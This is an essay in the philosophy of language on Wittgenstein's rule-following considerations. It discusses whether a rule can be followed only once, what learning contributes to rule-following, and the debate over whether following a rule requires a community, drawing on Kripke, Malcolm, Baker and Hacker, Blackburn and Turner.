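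In section 199 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein asked whether "only one person, only once in a lifetime" could do what we call following a rule. He answered that there cannot have been "only one occasion on which only one person followed a rule". He said the same of making a report and of giving or understanding an order, and called all of these, like playing chess, customs. He described his remark as a gloss on the grammar of the phrase "to follow a rule", so he was describing what we would be prepared to call following a rule, not predicting how often people will do it.

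### Three readings of "only once"

Section 199 could mean that nobody can follow a particular rule on one occasion unless somebody also follows it on another. It could mean that there can't have been only one act of rule-following in all of history. Or it could mean that nobody can perform only one act of rule-following in their life.

The claim about history is the weakest. If history had contained only one act of rule-following, that rule would have been followed only once, and the person who followed it would have followed a rule only once in their life. Anyone who thinks either of these is impossible must therefore accept the claim about history. But someone can accept that claim and still think that a world full of rules might contain one that applied only once.

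The claim about particular rules is implausible. Suppose a museum has a rule that if the alarm rings during the opening ceremony, the last person out must lock the garden door. The alarm rings, the curator leaves last and locks the door because the rule requires it, and the museum never holds another opening ceremony. He followed the rule, even though he had only one occasion to do so.

The same is true of orders. A sergeant can tell a recruit to shut a certain window, and the recruit can obey, even if nobody ever gives that order again. So Wittgenstein can't have meant that every order must be obeyed more than once. Since he discussed orders and rules together, he probably meant that there couldn't be a world with just one order, or just one act of rule-following.

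Section 204 supports this reading. Wittgenstein wrote that, as things are, he could invent a game that nobody ever plays. He then asked whether this would also be possible if mankind had never played any games. He didn't answer, but the words "as things are" suggest that the first case depends on there being other games. The inventor of an unplayed board game already knows what it is to take a turn or to win. If her game can have rules before anyone has played it, it would be odd to say that two people who played it only once didn't follow them.

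G. P. Baker and P. M. S. Hacker, in their line-by-line commentary on this part of the *Investigations*, thought that section 199 emphasises *recurrent* activity, not joint activity. Malcolm (1989), in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*, agreed that rule-following requires many occasions, but thought it also requires agreement between people. Wittgenstein's sentence is compatible with either view, because it excludes only the case of one person on one occasion. It does not exclude one person on many occasions, like Ayer's islander, or many people on one occasion. Although Malcolm defended the community view, he left out the words "only one person" when he translated the sentence, which makes it a remark about occasions alone.

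### Why a single act might not be enough

Suppose nobody has ever followed a rule, and a woman lays a white stone on a tree that has fallen across a path. If she is following a rule, it might be to mark fallen trees, or to mark anything that blocks the path. When she next comes to a boulder blocking the path, the first rule requires nothing and the second requires another stone. Her one act fits both rules, so it doesn't determine what would count as doing the same thing again.

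Even if the woman laid a thousand stones, they would still fit more than one rule, just as a thousand terms of a series fit more than one formula. In *Rule-Following*, Panjvani (2003) attributes to Wittgenstein a similar view about teaching, that instructions and training never fully determine how to apply a rule in cases we haven't considered, though we can still respond to those cases correctly. If Panjvani is right, repeating an act doesn't determine which rule the woman is following, whether she has laid one stone or ten.

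But laying more stones would give her a use for the word "same". At the second tree she can hesitate, think back to the first and decide that this is another of the same kind. She may later think she decided wrongly. If she only ever lays one stone, she has no earlier case to compare it with.

In the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, a posthumous collection of his notes, Wittgenstein asked how often someone must actually apply a rule before we have a right to speak of a rule. Malcolm, who quotes the question, says that Wittgenstein didn't answer it because nobody could. Two points determine a line only if we already know that it is straight. Similarly, we might be able to work out the woman's rule from a few stones if we already knew what sort of rules people in her world have, but she is the only person there who could have one.

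Another argument for the claim about history is that an act of rule-following needs certain surroundings. A man can sign a cheque, even if he does so only once in his life, only because there are banks. Wittgenstein held that the list of rules, the teaching of the game and the everyday practice of playing it connect the words "Let's play a game of chess" with all the rules of chess. If someone says these words and dies before moving a pawn, he has still proposed a game of *chess*, because other people have written the rules down, taught them and played by them.

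Section 199 ends with the remark that to understand a language is to have mastered a technique. A technique covers more than one case. Someone who can say what 68 + 57 is but can't do any other sum hasn't learned to add. But this requirement concerns what a person *can* do, and it isn't obvious that she must do it more than once. Baker and Hacker wrote that people show their mastery of a technique by exercising it on many occasions. That may be true, but a person can have an ability that she has had little chance to show.

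Malcolm also quotes a passage in which one chimpanzee scratches a figure in the earth once, and another then scratches a row of such figures. Wittgenstein denied that the first had given a rule or that the second had followed it, whatever went on in their minds. He then imagined something like instruction between them, with demonstration and imitation, successful and failed attempts, reward and punishment. If a chimpanzee trained in this way finally wrote rows of figures he had never seen before, Wittgenstein thought we *should* say that he was following a rule. This chimpanzee has practised, but he is continuing these figures for the first time. So Wittgenstein accepted that a first application can be rule-following if the right things have happened before it.

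### The country that lasts two minutes

The chimpanzees come from part VI of the *Remarks*, which Wittgenstein probably wrote between 1941 and 1944. In the same part he wrote that to describe language one has to describe a practice, not something that happens once. He then imagined a god who creates a country in the middle of a wilderness. The country exists for two minutes and is an exact copy of a part of England, with everything going on there. One man in it is doing exactly what a mathematician in England does when he calculates. Wittgenstein asked whether we ought to say that this man is calculating. He also asked whether we couldn't imagine a past and a continuation of the two minutes that would make us call what the man does something quite different.

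Suppose the two-minute man writes 25 × 25, then a few rows of figures, then 625. The mathematician in England who writes the same thing may have spent the morning on a problem about the area of a field, and he will use the 625 in his next line. Now imagine a people who have never counted anything, but who decorate cloth with numerals and learn by heart which rows look good together. One of them might make exactly the same marks in two minutes while designing a cloth. If so, the marks and movements in those two minutes aren't enough to tell us whether someone is calculating or designing a cloth. We also need to know something about what came before or after, and for the two-minute man there was nothing before and will be nothing after.

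The two-minute country has plenty of people, and even some repetition. Thirty children in one classroom might be writing out the seven times table. The example therefore goes further than section 199, which is about a solitary act. But the children have no past in which anybody established a custom of multiplying. One could agree with Wittgenstein that there can't have been just one act of rule-following in all history, and still think that these thirty children are doing sums.

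### First applications and last ones

Every new rule has a first application. Suppose a club decides on Monday that anyone who breaks a glass must put a coin in a jar, and on Tuesday a member breaks a glass and puts in a coin. He is following the rule. If following it required a second application, whether he followed the rule on Tuesday would depend on whether somebody else later broke a glass.

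A person may follow a rule only once because the second occasion never comes. Suppose a widow resolves to put a candle in her window on the first night of every month. She lights one on the first of May and dies the next day, having told nobody. It seems right to say that she followed her rule. The rule was general even though she applied it only once, because if she had lived she would have lit a candle on the first of June too, and would have been annoyed with herself if she had forgotten.

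*Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (McDowell 1984) describes a natural way of thinking about meaning that suits this argument. We think of meaning as a kind of contract: anyone who learns what a word means takes on an obligation to use it in certain ways later, *if* she has occasion to use it. A baker who signs a contract to deliver bread every Saturday has taken on an obligation even if he dies on the Friday. The widow had a commitment about June in the same sense, though she had made it only to herself. But the baker could sign a contract only because other people make and keep agreements. If nobody had ever done so, his signature would be a squiggle. The comparison therefore helps against the claim about particular rules but not against the claim about history.

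What the man would have done also matters in the two-minute country. If the country is an exact copy, so is the man's brain. If the god had let the country continue, the man would have written 676 for 26 × 26, and if he had written 635 for 25 × 25, he might well have gone back over his working. The cloth-designer would have done neither. We can imagine a continuation in which the man turns out to be designing a cloth, but we would have to give him different dispositions or have something interfere with him. Still, whatever his dispositions, he has no past, so someone who thinks that nobody can calculate without having *learned* to will deny that he is calculating.

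There is also Kripke's objection that what people would do isn't always what they should do. Perhaps the widow would have forgotten her candle in August. But this is no reason to prefer repetition. If she had lived and forgotten it, the extra months wouldn't have made the missing candle a lapse. If repetition was only supposed to make her rule general, her dispositions seem to do this at least as well.

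### A single game in a world without games

The widow already had a calendar and a language, and had followed rules all her life. To refute the claim about history, we would need an act of rule-following in a world that otherwise had none. Wittgenstein considered something close to this in section 200, where he imagined two people in a tribe that has no games. They sit at a chessboard and go through the moves of a game, with the same things going on in their minds as in those of chess players. He granted that we would say they were playing chess. He then supposed that they yell and stamp their feet instead, in a way that certain rules would translate into a game of chess. He asked whether we would still be inclined to call it a game, and with what right.

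We may be willing to speak of chess in the first case largely because of the board and pieces. The translation is weak evidence by itself, because someone who writes the translation table afterwards can translate almost any series of noises into a game of chess, even the sounds of a thunderstorm. We would have a better reason to call the stamping a game if one of the two sometimes stopped the other and made him take back a stamp.

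In section 205 an objector says that a custom isn't needed, because *intending* to play is a mental process. He thinks that two people could play a game of chess in a world without any other games, or even begin one and be interrupted. Wittgenstein replies by asking how the rules of chess are present in the mind of someone who intends to play it. The objector could answer as we did for the widow, and say that the players would object if someone moved a rook diagonally. This is less convincing here, because it is hard to see how two people could have come to treat a move as illegal if nobody had ever followed a rule before. A god could have made them that way, but then they would be like the inhabitants of the two-minute country.

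Rule-following may have developed too gradually for there to have been a first act of it, just as no one was the first person to speak Italian. This would answer the objection that somebody must have been the first to follow a rule, and that if a flood had drowned everyone that evening, there would have been only one act of rule-following. If the flood had come during a gradual development, there would have been some acts that were on the way to being rule-following, but no single act that clearly was.

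Ayer's islander doesn't help settle whether a rule can be followed only once, because he uses his sign for gulls repeatedly. Ayer's later complaint about Wittgenstein's methods is more relevant. According to the London Review of Books, Ayer wrote in his 1985 book that Wittgenstein only pretended to avoid theories, and "insinuated" them through well-chosen examples without much continuous argument. Section 199 is open to this complaint, because it denies that a rule could be followed only once and then offers little more than a list of customs.

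The reviewer replied that readers, Ayer among them, rarely consider that Wittgenstein might have been trying, as he claimed, to describe how we actually use the words that puzzle us. On this view, section 199 is a reminder about the phrase "follow a rule" and needs no theory behind it. If so, the fact that we would ordinarily say the curator and the widow followed a rule counts against taking the section to be about each particular rule. Ordinary usage is less help with the claim about history, because nobody has ever had to describe a world that contained only one act of rule-following.

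### Repetition in habits

A man who walks after lunch once doesn't yet have a habit of doing so. Habits need repetition because people usually acquire them by doing the same thing over and over. But a single event can show a disposition, as when a fragile glass breaks.

So repetition can't distinguish rules from habits. Malcolm quotes Wittgenstein's question about a thrush that keeps repeating the same phrase in its song: do we say that it gives itself a rule each time and then follows it? The thrush repeats itself more faithfully than most people who follow rules, but this gives us no reason to say it is following one.

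If anything, habits need more repetition than rules do. The curator who locked the garden door followed a rule, but he had no habit of locking that door when an alarm rang. He could understand what the rule required because he had often done other things, such as reading notices and carrying out instructions. To have the habit, he would have needed to lock the door repeatedly when an alarm rang.

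This helps explain why Winch's teacher tests pupils on things they could not have copied. A teacher might ask a pupil who has only ever counted in twos and fives to count in thirteens. If the pupil writes 13, 26, 39, 52, she can't be relying on a habit of counting in thirteens, though she may be relying on a habit of adding.

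## What does learning contribute?

The mathematician in England went to school, unlike his double in the two-minute country. People usually learn to follow rules from somebody else. Simpson (2013) points out that Wittgenstein brought up teaching and training throughout his later work, and not merely as a stylistic device. But people could need lessons in practice even if it were possible to follow a rule without them. Wittgenstein separated these two matters in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933–34.

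### Two ways to describe a lesson

A teacher points to yellow patches and says "yellow". Later she asks the pupil to take a yellow ball out of a bag, and he does. The *Blue Book* describes such a lesson in two ways. It may have been a drill that connected the word to the pupil's response, much as an electrician connects a switch to a bulb. Or it may have given the pupil a rule that he uses when he picks the ball, for example a chart with the word written next to a yellow sample.

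Wittgenstein used squaring to explain the difference between being *in accordance* with a rule and *involving* it. Someone teaches him to square numbers, writes down 1, 2, 3, 4 and asks for the squares, and he writes 1, 4, 9, 16 underneath. This row is in accordance with the rule of squaring but, like any finite series, also with any number of other rules. The same is true if he writes out 1 × 1, 2 × 2 and so on. But if he writes the rule down in algebra, as *x*², to get his results, what he does involves this rule and no other. A process involves a rule, in this sense, only if an expression of the rule is part of the process.

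Few people who follow rules would pass this test. Wittgenstein noted that when someone has learned chess from a list of rules, the rules need not be involved in his play. They would be involved if he looked up each piece in a table of permitted moves before he touched it, but only a beginner would bother to do that. The test can also be passed by someone who isn't following the rule. A pupil could write *x*² at the top of his page, take it to mean twice *x*, and carry on with 2, 4, 6, 8. The expression would be part of his calculation, but he wouldn't be squaring.

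Wittgenstein concluded from the distinction that a rule "does not act at a distance". If the pupil is consulting the chart now, we can see this without asking where he got it. If he isn't, having once been shown a chart doesn't make it part of what he is doing. The lesson, considered as a drill, is a cause of his response, but it is only a hypothesis that he needed this cause. Wittgenstein thought someone could conceivably understand and obey without ever having learned the language, though he admitted that this seemed extremely paradoxical.

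A pupil can cite a past lesson as a reason for what he does or as its cause. Suppose the teacher shows him a colour sample, tells him that it is called red and then asks him to paint a red patch. When she asks why he chose that colour, he may hold the sample against his patch and show that they match. This gives a reason, even if he painted the patch without thinking. He may instead say that she showed him the sample and that this colour has come into his mind ever since when he hears "red". This gives a cause. Both answers mention the lesson, but only the first could convince someone that the patch is the right colour. Winch later drew a similar contrast between two senses of "because of".

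### From copying to counting

In the *Brown Book*, which he dictated the following year, Wittgenstein described a child learning the names of building stones from a teacher who points and speaks. He said he was using "trained" just as we use it of animals, and that the child was taught by example, reward, punishment and the like. If people start out this way, some of them must later become able to do things that Winch's dog cannot.

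In section 143 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein described a pupil at this stage. The teacher writes out the numerals from 0 to 9 and perhaps guides the pupil's hand, but then the pupil must continue alone. One pupil copies the figures at random, and communication stops there. Another writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, swapping each pair. We are inclined to say that the second pupil has misunderstood, while the first doesn't seem to have got far enough to misunderstand anything. But a pupil may also swap the numbers on some days and write them at random on others.

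When a pupil makes a systematic mistake, such as swapping each pair of digits, the teacher can try to cure him of it as if it were a bad habit. Or she can accept his way of copying and teach him ours as a variant of it, by having him write his own row and then swap each pair back. Either method may fail. If he learns to write 0 to 9 and often gets it right, she underlines where the same digits recur in the units and then in the tens. At some point he may or may not continue by himself. Wittgenstein said that the effect of any further explanation depends on the pupil's reaction, and that there is no particular number of correct steps after which we may say that the pupil has mastered the system.

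More explanation therefore can't guarantee that a pupil understands, because each new explanation works only if he takes it in the normal way. It may then seem that the real change must be an event inside the pupil, the moment when he "gets it". Wittgenstein examined that moment by imagining that A writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and B, watching, exclaims that he can go on. B may have been trying out formulas and found that *n*² + *n* − 1 gives 19 for the fourth term and 29 for the fifth. He may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Or he may have written the next number without any particular thought.

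None of these events can be understanding itself, since B can understand the series without it, and a formula can occur to a person who doesn't understand it. According to Wittgenstein, the *circumstances* in which the formula occurs to B entitle him to say that he can go on. These presumably include his past. If he has used such formulas for years, we have more reason to believe him than if he read this one on a poster that morning. But his years of algebra might matter only because they make it likely that he will write 41 next.

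### The first word a pupil reads

Wittgenstein then turned to a simpler skill, reading aloud, and for this purpose he did not count understanding the text as part of reading. He imagined training human beings, or other creatures, as reading machines. A beginner who sees a written word makes random sounds, which sometimes happen to be roughly right. An onlooker who hears this happen says that the pupil is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. The pupil then gets more words right, and after a while the teacher says that he can read. Was he already reading when he got that early word right?

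In Wittgenstein's view, the question of which word the pupil read first has no sense unless we stipulate one. We could say, for example, that the first word a person reads is the one that begins his first run of fifty correct words. Similarly, if meteorologists date a drought from the first of fifteen dry days, every drought has a first day, but the weather that day was no different from that of an ordinary dry day. When the pupil began to read, the change was in his behaviour over a long run of words.

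The answer is different for a reading machine that turns marks into sounds as a pianola turns holes in a roll of paper into notes. We could say that the machine began to read when an engineer wired certain parts together, and we could name the first word it read. A natural reply is that pupils must be like this machine and that we just don't know enough about their wiring. On this view, if we could look into the brain, we would see the "reading connection" form and could say that the pupil read *this* word and not the one before.

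Wittgenstein answered by asking what the objector actually knew about these things, and whether he knew that there must be such a connection or thought it merely probable, and if so, how probable. If the objector is certain before anyone has looked, he is expressing his attachment to a way of picturing the matter rather than reporting a discovery about brains. Wittgenstein called this way of picturing it a form of representation that we find very appealing.

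Scientists know far more about the brain today, so the first part of this answer is somewhat weaker than it was. Suppose they found a pattern of connections that appears in nearly every child within a week of the teacher saying that the child can read. They would have found it by comparing children who could read with children who couldn't, relying on teachers to say which were which. If a child then turned up who had the pattern but read "cat" as "window" and "window" as "soup", nobody would insist that she could read. The scientists would conclude that the pattern was not enough for reading.

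The example of the reading machines does not rule out that facts about the brain could sometimes settle whether a pupil can read. People once recognised gold by its colour and weight, and chemists who started from samples chosen that way later found out which of them were not gold. A science of reading might correct teachers in the same way, say by showing that a child who seemed to read well was reciting pages she had memorised. But the example does show that teachers don't wait for such a science, and that they aren't guessing about a pupil's nerves when they say he can read. The question is less remote for neural networks, because researchers can inspect them at each stage of training.

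### Learning to add from a pill

Clara learned to add at school over several years. Tom can count but never learned to add. One night he swallows a pill that alters his brain so that he can do whatever Clara can do with sums. The next morning both write 125 for 68 + 57. If either forgets to carry and then gets a different total by counting coins, they look for the missing ten. Both can explain that 15 units make one ten and 5 units, and both object if somebody marks 125 wrong. We could instead suppose that Tom fell off a ladder and the knock on his head happened to have the same effect.

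Some descriptions of a person depend on how he came to be as he is. Nobody could become a war veteran by taking a pill, even if it gave him a soldier's scars, skills and memories. But a man can be immune to measles from either the illness or a vaccine. If rule-following is like immunity, Tom is following the rule for addition just as Clara is.

The *Blue Book* supports this answer with an example as well as with its general remark about teaching. Wittgenstein discussed a water diviner who says he feels in his hands that there is water three feet under the ground. This wouldn't be puzzling if the diviner had learned to estimate depths by digging whenever he had the feeling and measuring how far down the water was. But suppose he says that he never learned to do this, and that the words "three feet" simply spring to mind when his hands grow tense. Wittgenstein called this a perfectly good explanation,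 and added that the diviner's experience will be very useful if the words always agree with the depth. He insisted only that the diviner had to explain what he meant, because we couldn't work it out from the ordinary meaning of "three feet", so an explanation could make up for the learning the diviner lacked.

In the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagined a man who, under the influence of a drug, looks at marks that need not belong to any existing alphabet and utters words as if he were reading. He reads five of the marks as "above". Shown the same marks in reverse order, he reads "evoba", and he interprets them in the same way in further tests. Wittgenstein thought we might well be inclined to say that the man was making up an alphabet on the spot and reading by it. We are inclined to call this reading because he keeps to the same interpretation, although nobody taught him the alphabet.

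Others have thought that the past matters more than this. In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and by chance turns it into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks to his house and seems to greet his friends. Davidson held that it could not mean anything by its words because it had never learned them. Unlike the copy, Tom has spoken a language since childhood, and he lives among people who add. One can therefore agree with Davidson about the copy and still say that Tom is adding.

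There is also a case for denying it of Tom. In *On What an Explanation of Language Might Be*, Nash (1966) attacked the idea that learning a word means setting up a mental reflex. A person who is learning to drive takes instruction, and we can ask him why he is starting the car and not mowing the lawn. It makes no sense to instruct a baby to blink at a light, or to ask the baby why it blinks. If learning a word only set up a reflex, Nash argued, someone might understand what we say without having learned the language, which we would not ordinarily say of anybody. Nash thus used as an objection a possibility that Wittgenstein accepted as paradoxical but conceivable. This part of the argument seems weak, because our ordinary way of speaking developed among people who had all been taught, and they never had to decide what to say about someone who understood because of a pill.

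Nash had a better point about correctness. If someone's correct use of a word is our criterion for saying that the right mechanism has developed in him, we must be able to tell what is correct without referring to the mechanism. Similarly, the pill's maker can find out whether it has worked only if she can add, or can ask someone who can. If it left Tom answering 5 whenever a number was 57 or more, she would call it a failure, but she couldn't have learned that it had failed from his brain. This shows that Tom's standard of correctness doesn't come from the pill, but not that he needed lessons before he could meet it.

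Malcolm's 1989 paper relied on Wittgenstein's remark about the chimpanzees, who count as following a rule only after something like instruction. Meredith Williams goes further and holds that the way we learn a concept helps to make it the concept it is. On her account, a beginner can't yet judge whether his own answers are right, so they count as right or wrong only because a competent teacher treats them that way. The pupil who copied 1, 0, 3, 2 didn't know he was making a mistake, but it was a mistake because he was having a lesson in writing numerals.

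This explains well how someone can make mistakes before he understands the rule. But Tom skipped that stage, and even if beginners depend on a teacher, it doesn't follow that everyone who understands the rule was once a beginner. A supporter of Williams could reply that nobody would have a concept of addition if no one had ever taught it. This may be true, but it doesn't require that Tom himself had lessons.

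Correction may belong to the concept in another way, since a man who wrote 125 and would go on writing it whatever anyone showed him about coins, columns or tens would not seem to understand what he had written. But this requirement concerns how he responds to correction now, and Tom can meet it. The only reason he can't truthfully give is "that's how my teacher showed me", and many people who went to school have forgotten who taught them to carry. Tom can explain why one carries the ten, which is a better reason.

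Clara's schooling does give us evidence that we lack about Tom. If we see her do one sum and know that she passed her examinations, we can be fairly confident about the next. We would want to see Tom do many sums, including some that the pill's maker hadn't thought of.

### What passes from teacher to pupil?

In *The Social Theory of Practices*, the American social theorist Turner (1994) asked whether things such as traditions, paradigms, tacit knowledge and Wittgenstein's "inherited background" are really objects that people share or inherit, or whether "shared" is only a figure of speech. He started the book as an admirer of these ideas and ended up arguing against them. His question also applies to a class that has been taught to add, where it is easy to speak as if the teacher has given all the children the same thing.

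Turner's main objection concerned transmission. If a practice is something tacit that the members of a group share, it has to get from one person into another, and Turner argued that there is no plausible mechanism for this. The pupil sees what the teacher writes, hears what she says and finds out which of his answers she accepts. He forms his own habits from these, but nothing ensures that whatever tacitly makes the teacher write what she writes is the same in him. According to *The Habitual Conception of Action and Social Theory*, Turner concluded that a practice can't explain why people behave uniformly, and that their uniform behaviour instead explains why we talk of a practice.

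For example, one child works out 8 + 7 by counting on seven from 8. Another takes 2 from the 7 to make 10 and adds the remaining 5. Their teacher remembers that it is 15. All three give the same answer, and the teacher may never discover that each of them reaches it differently. Nash had already noticed that a mechanism for understanding words might work differently in different people.

Turner hasn't changed his mind about this. In *An Interview with Stephen Turner* (2025), by Shove, Baeriswyl and Turner, he denied that people have "cookie cutter brains" that have downloaded the same program. He thinks we notice practices mainly when our expectations fail. When a Chinese head of his department fell silent in conversation, Turner assumed that he had been unclear and repeated his point more forcefully, which produced more silence. He eventually learned from a travel guide that people used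 silence to show that they disliked what he was saying. He now puts more weight on public objects, such as screws with a standard thread, which help people fit their actions together without any common mental state.

Some defenders of practice theory have replied by citing neuroscience. Primates have "mirror neurons", which are active both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. These might help to explain how a learner picks up what a teacher does. But a pupil who could copy every movement of his teacher's hand as she wrote the even numbers up to 1000 would still have to decide what to write next.

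Rouse (2007), in *Practice Theory*, gave a more radical reply. He argued that Turner's criticisms apply only if a practice is a regularity underlying what people do, and he thinks Brandom's gerrymandering objection is a worse problem for that view. On his own view, performances belong to one practice because people can properly hold one another to account for them, by correcting, rewarding or imitating them, for example. Holding someone to account can itself be done rightly or wrongly, as Brandom's sanctions can. Rouse gives the example of a parent who tells a child, "We don't hit other children, do we?" As a report of what happens in the family, this is false, since the child has just hit someone, but the parent is using it to hold the child to a norm.

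If Rouse is right, the three people who reach 15 in different ways can take part in one practice, because each would have to answer for writing 14. Turner could accept that they correct one another and still ask how each learned to do it. Presumably each formed the habit separately, from different lessons. Turner says in the 2025 interview that his approach was always about explanation, and he objects to treating practices as things because it stops the explanation too early. Rouse doesn't offer the kind of explanation Turner wants. He holds that we can't reduce correctness to anything else, so he has no causal account of how a pupil acquires it.

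Other critics accept that individuals matter but think that Turner expects habits to explain too much. *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice* (1998) calls his account needlessly atomistic because it relies on individual habits for the whole explanation. In *Ability Theories of Practice and Turner’s Criticism of Bourdieu*, Zahle (2017) defends the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, whose theory she classes among those that appeal to abilities instead of rules. Appealing to abilities makes transmission less mysterious. A swimming teacher can teach two people to swim a length, one by breaststroke and the other by crawl, without putting the same thing into each. In this sense the children can both be able to add.

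But an ability to add is an ability to get sums *right*, and a habit by itself is neither right nor wrong. Turner's argument is convincing against the idea that a teacher hands on some hidden object. It is less convincing if it is meant to show that learning arithmetic is only a matter of acquiring habits. Turner could describe a child's willingness to count again and cross out a 14 as one more habit, acquired in her own way. But this habit, like Johnson's response to the coins, doesn't by itself explain why her first answer was wrong.

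## Does following a rule require a community?

In 1954 Ayer and Wittgenstein's followers disagreed about whether a lifelong Crusoe could have a language. By the 1980s Wittgenstein's interpreters disagreed about whether he had thought this possible. Hacker (2010) recalls in *Robinson Crusoe Sails Again* that the question had dropped out of sight in between. Readers had come to see that by a private language Wittgenstein meant one whose words for sensations have nothing to do with how people show them, and a castaway's words need not be like that. Kripke's 1982 book revived the question because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke took the community view of Wittgenstein's argument.

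Baker and Hacker replied in their commentary that Wittgenstein had never denied that a solitary person could follow a rule. When Malcolm defended the community view in a 1986 book, Hacker reviewed the book generously but called this part of it "demonstrably mistaken". In his 1989 reply, Malcolm admitted that he couldn't quote any remark of Wittgenstein's that Baker and Hacker had overlooked, and he found it odd that the release of most of the manuscripts had done nothing to settle the matter. Munz, who published more of this material in 2024, along with notes by Rhees, still hoped it would help clarify the old readings.

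### Kripke's Crusoe

Kripke's Wittgenstein concedes to the sceptic that no fact makes it true that Alice means plus. He asks instead when other people are entitled to *say* that she does, and answers that they are when her responses agree with theirs. For example, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can judge that a woman means green by "green" if we observe that she uses the word as we do. Similarly, a shopkeeper lets a new assistant work the till after she has given the right change for a few days.

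Kripke allowed that even a lifelong Crusoe might follow rules. He wrote that anyone who says Crusoe follows rules is "taking him into our community" and judging him by its criteria. But he denied that anyone considered *in isolation* follows a rule, whether or not that person is physically alone.

Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, doubts that this compromise is stable. He borrows the philosopher Michael Dummett's example of a man, alone since birth, who finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it. The man can do it on demand, so he isn't just lucky. Perhaps he has drawn some rough diagrams and can solve the cube only when he consults them. We would naturally say that he follows principles. We rely on our community's standards when we say this, but we also rely on them when we say that there is a tree on his island, and nobody infers that the tree, considered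 in isolation, isn't there. Blackburn thinks that the man, like the tree, would have been what he is whatever anybody thought about him.

It is also unclear what Crusoe's responses should agree with. Suppose Ayer's Crusoe has a sign for birds whose eggs keep through the winter. We have no word for this class of birds, so we can't check his use of the sign against our own. A visitor learning the sign will make mistakes at first and correct them by watching Crusoe. It would be strange if Crusoe's use could serve as the visitor's standard but had needed the visitor's approval to become one. Kripke could reply that we only have to find Crusoe consistent, in the way we find one another consistent. But then the test is how regularly Crusoe behaves, and other people matter only because they apply it.

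### What makes the whole community right?

The sceptic's argument against Alice was that she had added only finitely many pairs of numbers. The same is true of a village of a thousand people. Perhaps each villager understands "plus" differently, and their answers will differ on sums that none of them has tried. Blackburn calls such a community "thoroughly Goodmanned", after Nelson Goodman, the American philosopher whose puzzle about induction uses rules of this sort. If the sceptic asks the villagers what fact makes them not such a community, they have no better answer than Alice had.

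The villagers might say that they count one another as meaning plus so long as their answers agree well enough. Blackburn replies that Alice can do this too, comparing the members of a community to one person at different times. The sceptic can ask what makes Alice on Tuesday faithful to the rule she adopted on Monday, just as he can ask what makes one villager faithful to another's rule. If it is enough for the villagers to count one another as following the same rule, it should be enough for Alice on Tuesday to count herself on Monday as following the same rule.

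There does seem to be a difference, since a neighbour can catch a mistake that Alice would go on making. When Johnson repeats his written sum, he again forgets to carry and gets 115. But this shows only that neighbours are often better at checking, not that they are the source of the standard they check by. They aren't always better, either. If one schoolmaster had taught the whole village to forget the carry, everyone would confirm Johnson's 115, while a man alone with a pile of coins might discover it was wrong.

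A community could answer the sceptic if its agreement were itself the standard. Blackburn imagines an orchestra without scores, in which no instrument on its own has a right way to play. If most of the players are sounding notes from the chord of C major and one plays a C sharp, he is wrong only because he is out of harmony with the others. Arithmetic is different, because Alice would still be right to say that 57 + 68 is 125 even if everyone around her suddenly began to say 5. So a defender of the community view has to explain how rules could require a community even though what most of its members say can be wrong.

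### The rule and what accords with it

Baker and Hacker thought that no such explanation was possible, because a rule is *internally related* to the acts that accord with it. If different acts accorded with it, it would be a different rule. An order that didn't require 1002 after 1000, for example, would not be the order "+ 2". By contrast, a recipe is only externally related to the number of people who enjoy the dish, since it would still be the same recipe if nobody did. Baker and Hacker concluded that "the rule and nothing but the rule determines what is correct", and that anyone who puts a community's agreement between a rule and its applications has abandoned the internal relation.

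Malcolm agreed that the relation is internal, meaning that a person who multiplies 25 by 25 and doesn't get 625 has multiplied incorrectly. But he objected to Baker and Hacker's further claim that a rule's *extension*, the whole series of its correct applications, is given with the rule. In a manuscript from the early 1940s, Wittgenstein had written that a rule is not an extension, and that following a rule means *forming* an extension according to a general expression. Malcolm thought that people with similar training and equal intelligence could form different extensions. He asked how people could ever fail to agree in applying a rule if its extension came with it.

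Baker and Hacker could say that people disagree because they make mistakes, as they do in long division. But a rule can be "given" in two senses. Malcolm is right that if we give a stranger only the marks "+ 2" on a card, the marks alone don't determine a series. Baker and Hacker are right that if he has been taught to understand the marks as we do, he has a rule that requires 1002 after 1000, and he will be wrong if he writes 1004. We can't find out from the internal relation between the rule and its applications what it takes for the marks to express that rule, including whether it takes one person or many.

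Lane (2017), in *Excursus on Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, finds a similar dispute in the *Investigations*, between a platonist voice and one that appeals to a community's agreement. He argues that neither answers the problem adequately, and that seeing why both fail helps us better understand Wittgenstein's own view.

### Quiet agreement

Malcolm himself thought that a rule determines nothing without a background of what Wittgenstein called "quiet agreement". People hardly ever quarrel about whether two things are the same colour or two sticks the same length. If they constantly did, Malcolm thought, the words that express a rule would have no meaning. He imagined a busy junction in London where the signs are useless because drivers can't agree which way they direct them.

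He was not saying that a majority decides which way a sign points. A driver follows a signpost without asking other motorists for their opinions, and people call things red without asking how many others would. Malcolm quoted Wittgenstein's remark that our use of colour words works only when there is agreement, but that the *concept* of agreement doesn't enter into it.

In his 1939 lectures, Wittgenstein gave the example of people who multiply numbers with a thousand digits and, after a certain point, get different results however often they check them. He asked whether there would be a right result, and answered that this had "ceased to be a calculation". On Malcolm's view, then, results can be right or wrong only if people generally agree in them, but their agreement doesn't determine which results are right.

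This answers the objection about the orchestra, but it proves less about Crusoe than Malcolm supposed. Wittgenstein's example is about many people who can't agree, and Crusoe has nobody to disagree with. The closest equivalent would be if he got a different product every time he did the same multiplication, which would give us good reason to deny that he was calculating. But if his results agreed with one another, or he could find the mistake when they didn't, Wittgenstein's reason for saying there was no calculation wouldn't apply to him.

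Malcolm also relied on Wittgenstein's choice of words. Baker and Hacker accepted that people need to agree if they are to have *shared* rules or a *common* concept of addition. But Wittgenstein wrote that without agreement in what we call "red" *language* would come to an end, and Malcolm pointed out that he didn't write "shared language", there or in several similar remarks. This is some evidence for the community view, but it isn't very strong. A town planner may write that driving would be impossible if people didn't agree which side of the road to use. He is thinking about towns, and he needn't deny that someone could drive alone on an empty island.

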